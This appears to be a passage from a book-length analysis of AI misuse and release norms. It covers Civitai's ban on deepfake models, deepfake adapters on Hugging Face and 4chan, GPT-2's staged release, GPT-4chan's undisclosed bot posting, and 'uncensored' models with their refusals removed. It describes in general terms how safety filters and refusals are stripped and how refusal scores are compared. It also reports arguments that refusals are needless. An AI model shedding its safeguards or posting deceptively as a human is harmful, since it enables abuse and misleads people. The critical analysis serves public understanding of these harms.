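In the spring of 2025, when Civitai was about to lose its income, it banned several kinds of extreme content under pressure from its card payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site also stopped members from earning money with content that depicted real people, and made that content harder to find.

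Civitai lost its card processor despite these measures. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site had to suspend card payments from May 23, so users could no longer buy Buzz or start a new membership.

On May 22, Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and images of real people, even if the content was innocent. The ban included fan art of film characters if it showed the actor. Civitai said its talks with new payment partners depended on the change, which it had to finish that week. It also cited new laws in the United States and the European Union.

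In its announcement, Civitai in effect apologized to the creators. It acknowledged that they would be frustrated, noted that it had often spoken about the value of such content, and said it hoped to bring some of it back once there was a way to verify consent. It mentioned nonconsensual images only as a concern of legislators. Wagner and Cetinic likewise observe that the company presented the ban as compliance and did not acknowledge the ethical problem behind it.

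Outside pressure also shaped the face-swapping project's rules, but its leaders later defended those rules as their own. Civitai's management, by contrast, gave members no reason to think that copying a woman's face without asking was wrong, which made the ban easy to resent. The ban still had an effect. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that it would significantly hamper the production of nonconsensual pornography, at least for a time.

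Payment companies could achieve in weeks what press reports and researchers had not achieved in two years, because Civitai could not sell anything without them. But the companies were worried about being associated with pornography, and a rule designed to satisfy them made no exception for satire. The models Civitai deleted included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might reasonably have used to mock him.

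### The move to Hugging Face

Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before deleting them. Members had begun organizing on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when they realized the rules would change, and now hurried to copy as many models as they could. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face that July. The reporter identified them with help from Wagner and Cetinic, who had a list of the models Civitai had deleted.

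The uploaders called their copies an archive, but gave them generic names that concealed whom they depicted. The group had only hundreds of members, yet it undid part of the ban. Because the members were a tiny fraction of Civitai's users, their actions are weak evidence of what the others thought of the ban.

Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the copies that 404 Media found amounted to at most about a tenth of them. Others may have been on Hugging Face under names that nobody had matched to the deleted models, or on people's own computers. Even so, anyone looking for an adapter depicting a particular woman after the ban had to search harder and was less likely to find it.

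On paper, Hugging Face had a stricter rule than Civitai's old one. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, and they thought models of real people probably broke it. 404 Media, however, found no explicit ban on such models, only one on sexual content made without consent. In 2024, several of the company's leaders wrote an article that called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice." Yet the models were still online more than a week after the report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

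Hugging Face later removed some of what the reporters had found, but in June 2026 Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* showed that the problem continued. One user had published more than a dozen adapters explicitly intended to make fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. The filenames showed that the adapters were meant for use with a model known mainly for pornography, and none had an age check. Transformer also found adapters of entertainers, some of whom first became famous as teenagers. Most of the users it had identified a year earlier still seemed to have accounts, although some or all of their files were gone.

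Hugging Face also let people run models on its website without downloading them. AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates technology companies, tested nine of the most popular image editors there in the summer of 2026. It asked each to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, so that no real person would be harmed. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that seven of the nine complied. A letter dated July 30 on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) questioned what, if anything, the company was doing to protect women and children from exploitation.

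Hugging Face's leaders had publicly condemned this abuse and the company's rules prohibited it, but the abuse continued. The company mostly removed models after someone else had found them, so journalists and researchers did much of the searching.

### Requests and teachers on 4chan

Model-sharing sites reveal more about what creators publish than about whom other people want to target. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines those targets on 4chan, a message-board site where most users post anonymously. On the board it studies, people post a photograph of someone and ask for a sexual image or video based on it, and others, whom users call "wizards," produce it.

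The researchers collected the board's archived threads for 41 days, from January 27 to March 8, 2026. They used a series of automatic detectors to pick out sexual deepfakes among the images. They also checked a sample of 200 videos, found that over 98 percent were AI-generated sexual content, and counted all the remaining videos as such. The total was 24,105 items, about a third of them videos.

Of these items, 55.8 percent depicted people who were not celebrities, under a definition of celebrity broad enough to include influencers with more than 10,000 followers. The share of non-celebrities was higher in the requests, at about three-quarters of 16,876. Both figures depend partly on the same celebrity-recognition software, which was right about 88 percent of the time in a test of 100 images. If it often missed minor celebrities, both figures are too high.

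Cui and colleagues contrast their result with the 4.7 percent reported in earlier research and conclude that abusers have shifted toward ordinary people. Some of that difference comes from where researchers looked. One earlier study covered a marketplace that accepted only celebrities, and model-sharing sites skew toward famous faces because more people will download them. Private targets may have been common before anyone counted them. But there is also good reason to expect a real shift. Hobbyists used to need many pictures of a person, which made actresses the easiest targets, but newer tools can work from one.

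The researchers identified 61 users who posted under a name and had each contributed at least five items. Together these users made about a fifth of the items in the dataset, and the most prolific made 780. More than 90 percent of posts on the board were anonymous, however, so nobody knows whether a few people also made most of the rest.

These producers attracted requests as well as answering them, and they had started all five of the busiest request threads. Some seemed to want recognition, while others gave contact details for paid work elsewhere. Seventeen of the 61 also gave newcomers practical advice on making such images, which the face-swapping project's leaders had refused to do. Cui and colleagues believe this teaching will keep the community going even if its leading producers leave, but they do not trace any newcomer who became a producer.

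Six of the ten most active producers had opened threads with their own rules for requests. Some accepted requests only for images of private individuals, or only of women of a certain age or ethnicity. Some told requesters to give the woman's name and explain how they knew her, and promised to favor those who did. None of the rules quoted in the study mention consent.

Sykes and Matza's point about absent or unknown victims does not fit someone who asks for a fake nude of an acquaintance, or a producer who wants to hear about her before making it. Examples from Cui and colleagues suggest that the victim's identity was part of the appeal for some participants. Cui and colleagues attribute such behavior to anonymity and weak moderation, which they say created a setting where people rarely questioned it. "Rarely" is an impression, since they did not count objections.

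The board also helped keep banned models in circulation. Users had posted links to 4,216 models that were still available, of which 1,451 were openly sexual. The sexual models included 864 adapters of specific people, nearly all of them female celebrities. Almost all the sexual models were on a single archive that preserves files removed from other sites, and almost all of those had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face. The original host had deleted 63.0 percent of them at least once, but people could still download them.

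The 63 percent figure cannot be applied to all deleted models, because the researchers looked only at ones that 4chan users had shared and the archive exists to collect deleted models. It does show that a model can keep circulating after a hosting site removes it. Cui and colleagues conclude that sites should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication.

### Laws on the tools and their makers

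Until recently, lawmakers focused mostly on the images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires online platforms to remove them on request. Civitai cited the law when it banned models of real people, but publishing an adapter that can make intimate images is different from publishing the images themselves.

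According to Transformer, as of June 2026 sharing nonconsensual sexual images was illegal in both the United States and the United Kingdom, and creating them was illegal in the UK and some American states. Neither country had a ban in force on distributing tools for creating them, although the UK had passed one. The UK's Online Safety Act had already affected Civitai, which became unavailable to visitors there in July 2025 as the act took hold.

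AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a European Union measure that prohibits AI systems designed to create nonconsensual sexual content and those that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The European Parliament approved the measure on June 16, 2026, with a planned start date of December 2. When the report was published, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, still had to formally adopt the measure.

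The part about safeguards matters most for dual-use tools. A developer who never intended to help anyone make pornography could still break the rule by doing too little to prevent it, which would weaken the defense that a program is only a tool. It is less clear how the rule would apply to an anonymous hobbyist who publishes an adapter, which works only when combined with another developer's model. AI Forensics notes that critics may find the wording too narrow to cover every kind of harm.

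American authorities have so far had more success against sites that show deepfakes. Bradbury (2026) reports in *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA* that the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 websites in September 2026 with deepfake videos of some 1,200 people. It was the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfakes. It took the videos on those sites offline but did not affect the models people use to make new ones.

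## GPT-2, its copies and GPT-4chan

Members of Civitai could upload a model without giving a reason, but machine-learning researchers have argued publicly about whether to release models since February 14, 2019. That day OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word, which lets it write passages of its own. Within months, outsiders had copied GPT-2 and had to decide whether to withhold their copies too. In 2022, hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning a colleague who had used a language model to post on 4chan.

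### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had upvoted. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. It could continue a prompt for a page or more, although the text was sometimes repetitive or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. OpenAI published a small version and a technical paper, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

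OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected other researchers to be able to copy GPT-2, but hoped that withholding the model would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what such models might do. It also described the decision as "responsible disclosure," a term for the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. The comparison was loose, because a vendor can fix a software flaw during the delay, but OpenAI had no similar fix for people's willingness to believe what they read.

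In May, OpenAI replaced its open-ended refusal with what it called a staged release, in which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the company's original stance.

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full model | What OpenAI did alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8 percent | Published a technical paper |
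| May | 355 million | 23 percent | Gave larger versions to research partners and published sample outputs |
| August | 774 million | 50 percent | Published a legal agreement for sharing models between organizations |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100 percent | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Other groups followed OpenAI's example for a while. By August, Hugging Face had decided not to release a large conversational model based on GPT-2, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had held back the larger versions of Grover, a similar model. By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had published a copy of the full-size model.

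Between stages of the release, OpenAI's partners tested how people might misuse the model. In research from Cornell University, 72 percent of one group of readers found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute further trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and found that these versions could produce propaganda for each ideology.

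Detecting machine-written text was also hard. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's output, but the company had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of human writing, a website with a million human-written posts a day would mislabel 10,000 of them as machine-written.

OpenAI nevertheless released the full model in November. Cornell had given it a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI thought the increase was small enough to favor release. This reasoning resembles that of the flight reviews before the Challenger accident, in which engineers judged each new level of damage against damage they had already accepted. The increase looks larger when measured from the 355-million-parameter version, which had scored 6.07. However,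 OpenAI measured the difference at each stage, and had said in August that misuse of the version then public could change its plans.

The company also reported no strong evidence of misuse, beyond some discussion of spam and phishing, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Only the smaller versions had been public until then, so this was weak evidence about the largest. It also did not prove that staging the release had prevented harm, since the company would have seen the same result if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

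### Publicity and the cost to research

Many people on social media and in the press accused OpenAI of a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an appeal to the company to publish its model, describes a flurry of news coverage about AI research that was becoming "too dangerous to release." The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticized its release strategy, particularly for the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up.

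The charge is hard to settle because it concerns motives. OpenAI had written in its charter nearly a year earlier that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published, so it did not invent the policy for GPT-2. It also kept to its release schedule after other organizations had released larger models. But OpenAI may have sincerely worried about misuse and also enjoyed the attention.

The complaint that withholding the full GPT-2 harmed science was more concrete, because researchers without the model could not adapt it or check OpenAI's results directly. Researchers were using large pretrained models as starting points for other tasks, such as answering questions or judging whether a review was favorable. OpenAI partly conceded this when it wrote that nobody could control research in these areas without slowing progress in AI as a whole.

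*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching and research group fast.ai, makes the case for releasing the model because that side had received little thoughtful attention, but it does not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* rejects the comparison with Photoshop that critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold the model often made. It argues that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

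### Two copies and two decisions

Connor Leahy tried to reproduce the full GPT-2 in 2019, while he was a student. He spent about 200 hours and several hundred euros of his own money, and Google provided free computing through a program for researchers. He announced that he would publish the model on July 1. He thought wide access might help people learn to deal with misinformation, much as some of the face-swapping developers hoped that more deepfakes would teach viewers to doubt them. But he invited anyone who disagreed to change his mind, and promised to say "oops" if they succeeded.

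Members of OpenAI's staff talked with Leahy for about an hour. He came away with more respect for how carefully they had considered the matter, but he still meant to publish. Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, then made a different argument. He said that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns. If they ridiculed or outcompeted anyone who delayed a release, everyone would be under pressure to release models without enough care. This persuaded Leahy not to publish, although he still stood by most of his original case.

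Leahy's copy had also turned out to be no threat. His *Addendum* on its evaluation reports that the copy matched GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse, and was weaker even than the small version OpenAI had released in February. Leahy wrote that this discovery at first made him more inclined to publish and that his eventual restraint was mostly symbolic. The episode shows someone following a new norm while doubting that it made sense in his own case. It doesn't show that he would have withheld a model that worked, because he gave up little by withholding this one.

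After OpenAI's August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, argued that OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 could protect the public only if the model was difficult to copy. The two students had no experience in language modeling. They adapted Grover's published code, collected web pages through Reddit links as OpenAI had, and used about $50,000 worth of computing time from Google.

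Their other reason was that publishing a model could help people build detectors, since research on Grover had found that the models best at generating fake text were also useful for detecting it. OpenAI gave the same reason when it released its full model in November. It also admitted that publishing its detector would help adversaries learn to evade it.

Gokaslan and Cohen showed that a determined group could copy GPT-2, but this was a better argument against relying on secrecy than for publishing their copy. Spammers with no machine learning training and no donated computers could not have copied the model themselves, and they no longer needed to once the pair published theirs. But several organizations already had copies, and OpenAI had said in August that it planned to release its own full model in a few months. Publishing the copy therefore added, at most, the risk of people having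 the model a few months early.

### EleutherAI's case for open models

Leahy soon became a leading advocate of open models. In July 2020, he, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to copy GPT-3. OpenAI offered this much larger successor to GPT-2 only as a service on its own computers, and had announced no plan to publish the model's parameters.

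EleutherAI based its case for releasing models mainly on safety research. Researchers studying how a model works inside need the model itself, and some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, so the group was confident that others could safely study models of that size before anyone built more dangerous ones. VentureBeat quotes Leahy as saying that cheap, convincing digital content was coming whether or not EleutherAI released a model, and that the group could do the most good by giving academics access. Biderman, a leader of the group, later told the US Senate that the group's founders believed withholding GPT-3 had held back research on the model's limitations and biases.

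EleutherAI also argued that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper describing it, because the paper showed how simple the method was. OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best. In EleutherAI's view, the most dangerous 1 percent of actors would probably cause nearly all the harm and could pay to train their own models, so keeping everyone else out was "security theatre" that cost large companies little.

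These percentages were guesses, and the argument applies much better to some harms than to others. A government planning a propaganda campaign could train its own model. On Civitai, by contrast, much of the harm came from ordinary people using models built by others. The case for research access is stronger, but it does not show that everyone must have access.

EleutherAI agreed with OpenAI that developers should sometimes withhold a model, but disagreed about when. It would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do.

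EleutherAI released GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, each among the largest publicly available models of its kind. It conducted nearly all its research in public chat channels. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) explain in *EleutherAI* that members seriously considered the release of each major model but could not give every conversation the same scrutiny. They relied on "community norms" to ensure that people shared dual-use information responsibly, without spelling out what those norms were.

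### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups can each release a model, the most optimistic group effectively makes the decision. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes the general problem. It assumes that every group wants what is best for the public and that they differ only in judging whether a step would be beneficial. If the step is harmful, having more groups makes it more likely that at least one will misjudge it and go ahead, even if no group is biased toward action.

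Suppose that ten groups have copies of a model that would do more harm than good, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging its release safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 65 percent. With *N* groups and a chance *p* of error for each, the probability of release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At the same 10 percent error rate, it is 41 percent for five groups and 88 percent for twenty.

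Sharing information is one remedy, since it may resolve the disagreement. A group that cannot consult the others can demand stronger evidence before it acts, especially if many others could also act. The groups can also vote. In the example with ten groups, the chance that a majority would wrongly favor release is about 1 in 7,000. Bostrom and his coauthors cite a precedent in biology, where American researchers agreed in 1974 to pause experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for the work.

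Leahy used two of these remedies. He published his reasoning and listened to objections, then deferred to OpenAI even though he still disagreed. Bostrom and colleagues recommend such deference as "comply in action, defy in thought."

The 65 percent figure holds only if the groups make their mistakes independently. If they consult one another or rely on the same expert, their errors overlap and the risk falls. If all ten always reach the same verdict, the chance of a harmful release is 10 percent, the same as for a single group. The model also applies only to people acting for the public good, not to someone who publishes for money or attention.

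If releasing a model is beneficial, it helps to have many groups that can release it. If ten groups decide independently and each has only a 10 percent chance of recognizing that a useful model is safe, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will publish it, compared with 10 percent if one group controls the decision. GPT-2 may have been such a case, given how little misuse OpenAI found. If so, Gokaslan and Cohen corrected excessive caution by releasing their copy.

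Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history does not clearly favor conformity. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret US study of the Vietnam War, presumably opposed leaking them, but many now admire Daniel Ellsberg for doing so. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, goes further, arguing that loyalty, habit and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, and that anyone who wants restraint should point to a specific harm. The reply allows for extra caution with weapons technology. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that the usual pressures are weaker in modern science, where researchers win prizes for being first. That kind of competition worried Leahy when he changed his mind.

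### GPT-4chan

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher known for explaining papers on YouTube, built a model called GPT-4chan on EleutherAI's GPT-J. According to the academic essay *Automated Trolling*, he trained it on posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism and misogyny. Mellor (2022) reports in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that the training data contained 134.5 million posts from a period of three and a half years.

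Kilcher then ran several copies of the model as bots on the same board without disclosing that they were bots. According to The Next Web, they left more than 15,000 replies in one day, over a tenth of everything posted there. He improved the bots and ran them for another day, and they wrote more than 30,000 posts in all. Some users noticed a suspiciously busy poster whose messages appeared to come from the Seychelles. Kilcher was pleased that "Seychelles" had become slang on the board and called it "a good legacy." He also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

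On June 21, 2022, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning the deployment (The Gradient, 2022). By July 5, it had 360 signatures, including those of researchers at DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. The signatories accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech to detect it. They objected that Kilcher had deceived people and spread hateful messages for what he called "a prank and light-hearted trolling."

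Kilcher answered that the board was already so toxic that a bot writing in its style hardly changed it. Sykes and Matza would call this denial of injury. He may be right about regular users, but they had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the bots' posts could also reach newcomers. Kilcher also pointed out that GPT-4chan beat GPT-3 on a test of truthful answers. A much smaller version of GPT-3 reportedly did even better, because the test penalizes repeating popular misconceptions and larger models had learned more of them. In any case, he could have run the test without posting anything on 4chan.

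Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* accused the signatories of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" toward a single independent researcher. The letter was lopsided, with employees of some of the world's largest companies criticizing one man. It was also an unusual sanction because the signatories admitted that AI researchers lacked shared norms for developing and deploying models. They were trying to establish a rule by punishing someone for breaking it. But few of them would have thought it acceptable, even before the letter, to secretly post 30,000 hateful messages.

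Hugging Face at first left the model's files up but disabled the tool that let visitors try the model on the website. It then blocked downloads but kept the page online. The company could not recall the copies people already had, a problem the developers of DeepNude had also discovered. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticized Kilcher's 4chan experiment and said the company would probably have tried to talk him out of it.

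A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, suggested the affair as a case study in the unilateralist's curse. It partly fits, because EleutherAI's decision to publish GPT-J let one person act without anyone's permission. But Kilcher described his purpose as a prank, so he had not simply made an honest mistake about the public good. The affair is also a counterexample to EleutherAI's claim that the people who matter most could build models themselves. Kilcher had plenty of expertise, but GPT-J still saved him the most expensive part of the work. Brookings likewise used GPT-4chan to illustrate what could happen as such models became more widely available.

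There is little evidence that the condemnation changed what people did later. Kilcher went on to help lead Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. He does not seem to have repeated the stunt, but he might not have done so even without the condemnation. The letter set no procedure for judging future releases, and within a year hobbyists were publishing language models with their refusals removed. Most of them did not depend on the signatories for jobs or recognition, so a letter gave them little reason to stop. Hugging Face's decision was more effective in that it made this model harder to get.

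### What language researchers say about misuse

Surveys suggest that researchers disapprove of careless release more often than they act to prevent misuse. In a survey of specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, 59 percent agreed that it is unethical to build systems that people can easily misuse (Michael and colleagues, 2022). *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) cites this result and adds a new survey.

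The researchers ran the survey from April to the end of June 2022 and analyzed 48 complete responses. Of the respondents, 77 percent considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 percent thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, 31.8 percent said they did nothing, which was the most common answer, and 22.7 percent said they tried to choose topics they thought were unlikely to cause harm. Those who considered misuse usually did so while planning a project or writing it up, and less often after publication, when others could start using the work.

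Some of this inaction may come from not knowing what to do. Only 37.5 percent felt positive about their institutions' support, and university ethics boards mostly consider a study's participants, not the people its results might later harm. Kaffee and colleagues proposed a checklist that authors could complete alongside their papers.

The survey is too small to represent the field. Only 256 people began it, and those who finished were probably more interested in misuse than most. Nearly all were in Europe or North America. The survey was open during the GPT-4chan affair, so it cannot show whether attitudes changed afterward. The 59 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because "easily misused" might describe a program for generating fake reviews or almost any good language model. The other 41 percent is a large minority for a field trying to agree on a norm. Many of these people may think,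 as the face-swapping developers did, that whoever misuses a system is responsible.

### Staged release after GPT-2

OpenAI hoped that GPT-2 would serve as a test case for other developers, and some researchers tried to formalize its approach. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends audits during a staged release and suggests that a neutral board decide who gets early access. If the developer controlled access, auditors might fear losing it for publishing unflattering results. OpenAI did not have this safeguard for GPT-2 because it chose its own partners.

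A staged release also requires the developer to keep control of the model until the last stage. In 2022, Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as an online service, without publishing the model's parameters. Somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

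Falling costs also weakened the original case for delaying GPT-2. Willison (2024) notes in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train a similar model for about $20. Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, compared the decision to a financial trade in which someone has the right idea but the wrong timing. People eventually used language models for spam and propaganda, but GPT-2 was too early and too weak to be the main cause.

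Developers of the strongest models mostly stopped working toward publication. They kept the parameters on their own servers and decided who could use the service, while other companies published their models' parameters in full. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) argue that limits on access are justified when the possible harm is serious, other measures are not enough, and the limits can target misuse without blocking too much legitimate use. Such limits are hard to maintain once a model is public. For example, someone who downloaded an early version of Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

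Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos models in 2026 met these conditions better than GPT-2's had. The company withheld the first model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general use because it was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected companies and open-source organizations so that they could use the delay, as in coordinated disclosure, to repair their software before attackers had similar models. In 2019, OpenAI's partners could study GPT-2's propaganda but had no comparable way to fix the problem. Anthropic also had no plan to publish its models' parameters at the end of the process.

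The Mythos restrictions still depend heavily on Anthropic's judgment, since the company chose both the risk that mattered and the organizations that received help. They also cannot stop another developer from releasing a model with the same abilities, a problem that became part of the 2026 dispute over open-weight models. EleutherAI, which once focused on making large models available, now also works on safeguards that would keep working after a model's parameters are public. Leahy has moved further from his earlier position. He is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*.

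## Language models with their refusals removed

Hobbyists began publishing uncensored models, language models altered to stop refusing harmful requests, in 2023, the year after researchers condemned GPT-4chan. Companies train chatbots to refuse questions such as how to build a bomb, but anyone who can download a model's parameters can change it to answer them. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers could defeat the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight language models they tested.

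Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored models. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story from May, counted over 6,000 of one common type, up from about 600 in 2024. It attributed the growth partly to new software that lets people without training in AI make them. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) put the number of models made to lack safeguards at about 7,000. The two counts are based on different search terms, so the lower 2026 figure does not show a decline.

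### The case for removing refusals

Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, gave an early defense of removing refusals in *Uncensored Models* (2023). He called OpenAI's restrictions "actually pretty good" for general purposes and agreed that a chatbot on a public website should resist explaining how to make bombs or methamphetamine, but he objected to the same restrictions in a model running on his own machine.

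Hartford's bluntest argument was about ownership. He wrote that a toaster toasts when its owner wants and a knife cuts what its owner wants, so an AI on his computer should answer his questions without arguing. This is close to Freedom 0, which the face-swapping developers also relied on. It is a good argument for letting people alter their own copies, but it doesn't justify publishing altered models for strangers to download, as Hartford did.

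Hartford also complained of needless refusals. In one example, a user writing a spy story asked a model to hide the message "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations about success. The model refused on the grounds that it could not assist with espionage. Novelists face the same problem when their characters commit rape, torture or murder. Hartford also defended erotic role-play as a legal use, and he thought that wanting to know how a bomb works was completely different from building one.

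The complaint about fiction is reasonable, but removing all refusals goes much further than is needed to address it. A novelist needs a model that will write a murderer's dialogue, but doesn't need its help to plan a real murder. Someone who has just watched a model mistake a word puzzle for espionage may doubt that any company will distinguish such requests well, and may prefer a crude remedy that is available now.

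Hartford's political argument was that open models had learned their refusals, and an American, liberal outlook, from OpenAI's ChatGPT. He thought Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserved their own model. He proposed "composable alignment," in which people start from a model without restrictions and add the values they choose. A reader asked how Hartford could recognize a biased answer, and whether he would only be replacing one bias with another. A person who downloads an uncensored model can also use it without adding any values.

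Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a widely used program for removing refusals, made a similar argument in 2026. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decided what was acceptable, and that this created "a stifling intellectual climate." He also feared that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, their power would become permanent. That concern deserves an answer even from critics of his program, because a company or government that controls a model can use it without the limits it imposes on the public.

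Security research provides the most practical justification. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards could help catch criminals and test defenses. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said police might use one to simulate an attack. Administrators on Bugtraq had wanted exploit code for much the same reason.

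Both developers leave responsibility with the user. Hartford told readers that they were responsible for a model's output just as they were for a knife or a car. Weidmann compared AI to a search engine and called criminal use "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools." But Hunter had seen some altered models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement, which a search engine would not offer, though it might turn up the same information. He worried about what that encouragement might do to someone with no other company.

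Hartford argued openly that the rule for public chatbots should not apply to him, so he does not appear to have been excusing the breach of a rule he accepted. He told anyone completely opposed to uncensored models that they were probably on the wrong blog. In a later post, *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he wrote that he had asked OpenAI's GPT-4, a model with its refusals intact, to criticize his essay because human opponents tended toward "shrill demagoguery." He found some validity on both sides but judged his own argument "of course, correct."

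### What the word "uncensored" implies

Weidmann calls the training that produces refusals "censorship," which implies that someone in authority is suppressing legitimate speech and that removing a refusal restores a freedom. A model that will not discuss a government's crimes is somewhat like a censored newspaper. But refusing to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, is withholding a service, as a locksmith does when refusing to help a burglar, and few people would call that censorship.

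Safety researchers also use loaded vocabulary. "Guardrails" stop people from falling, so the word makes anyone who removes them sound reckless before the argument has started. It also makes it harder to notice when a safeguard is protecting a company's reputation. The *Digdeep Podcast* (2026), from the German machine learning center MCML, discusses how the mechanisms that keep models from producing harmful content can also be used to censor, and how much influence this gives to whoever decides what a model may say.

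"Uncensored" also covers very different products. A model that writes erotic stories and one whose maker advertises it for breaking into computers may carry the same label, so a community member who defends the first can seem to defend the second. Critics blur the same distinction when they cite the total number of uncensored models as a measure of danger.

### Downloads and refusal scores

Like the game modders whose names stayed on popular mods, people who publish uncensored models can earn a reputation from downloads. *Free software easily strips guardrails from Meta, Google's open AI models* reports Weidmann's figures of more than 3,500 "decensored" models and 13 million downloads for his program. Downloads indicate interest, but one person may download many models and use none of them for harm.

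Members also compare refusal scores, the percentage of harmful test requests that a model still turns down. A company's safety team wants a high score, but people who make uncensored models treat a low one as a sign of skill. One creator on Hugging Face advertises a model that refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests. The score does not measure whether the answers are correct or what anyone did with them. Comparing scores turns the removal of a safeguard into a technical contest that ignores the people who might be harmed.

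404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reports that the venture capital firm, which also invested in Civitai, gave Hartford a grant of undisclosed size so that he could work without pressure to make a profit. Readers of his essay thanked him for helping their research, though one mocked him for presenting a wish for erotic role-play as a fight for justice.

### Hugging Face's policy

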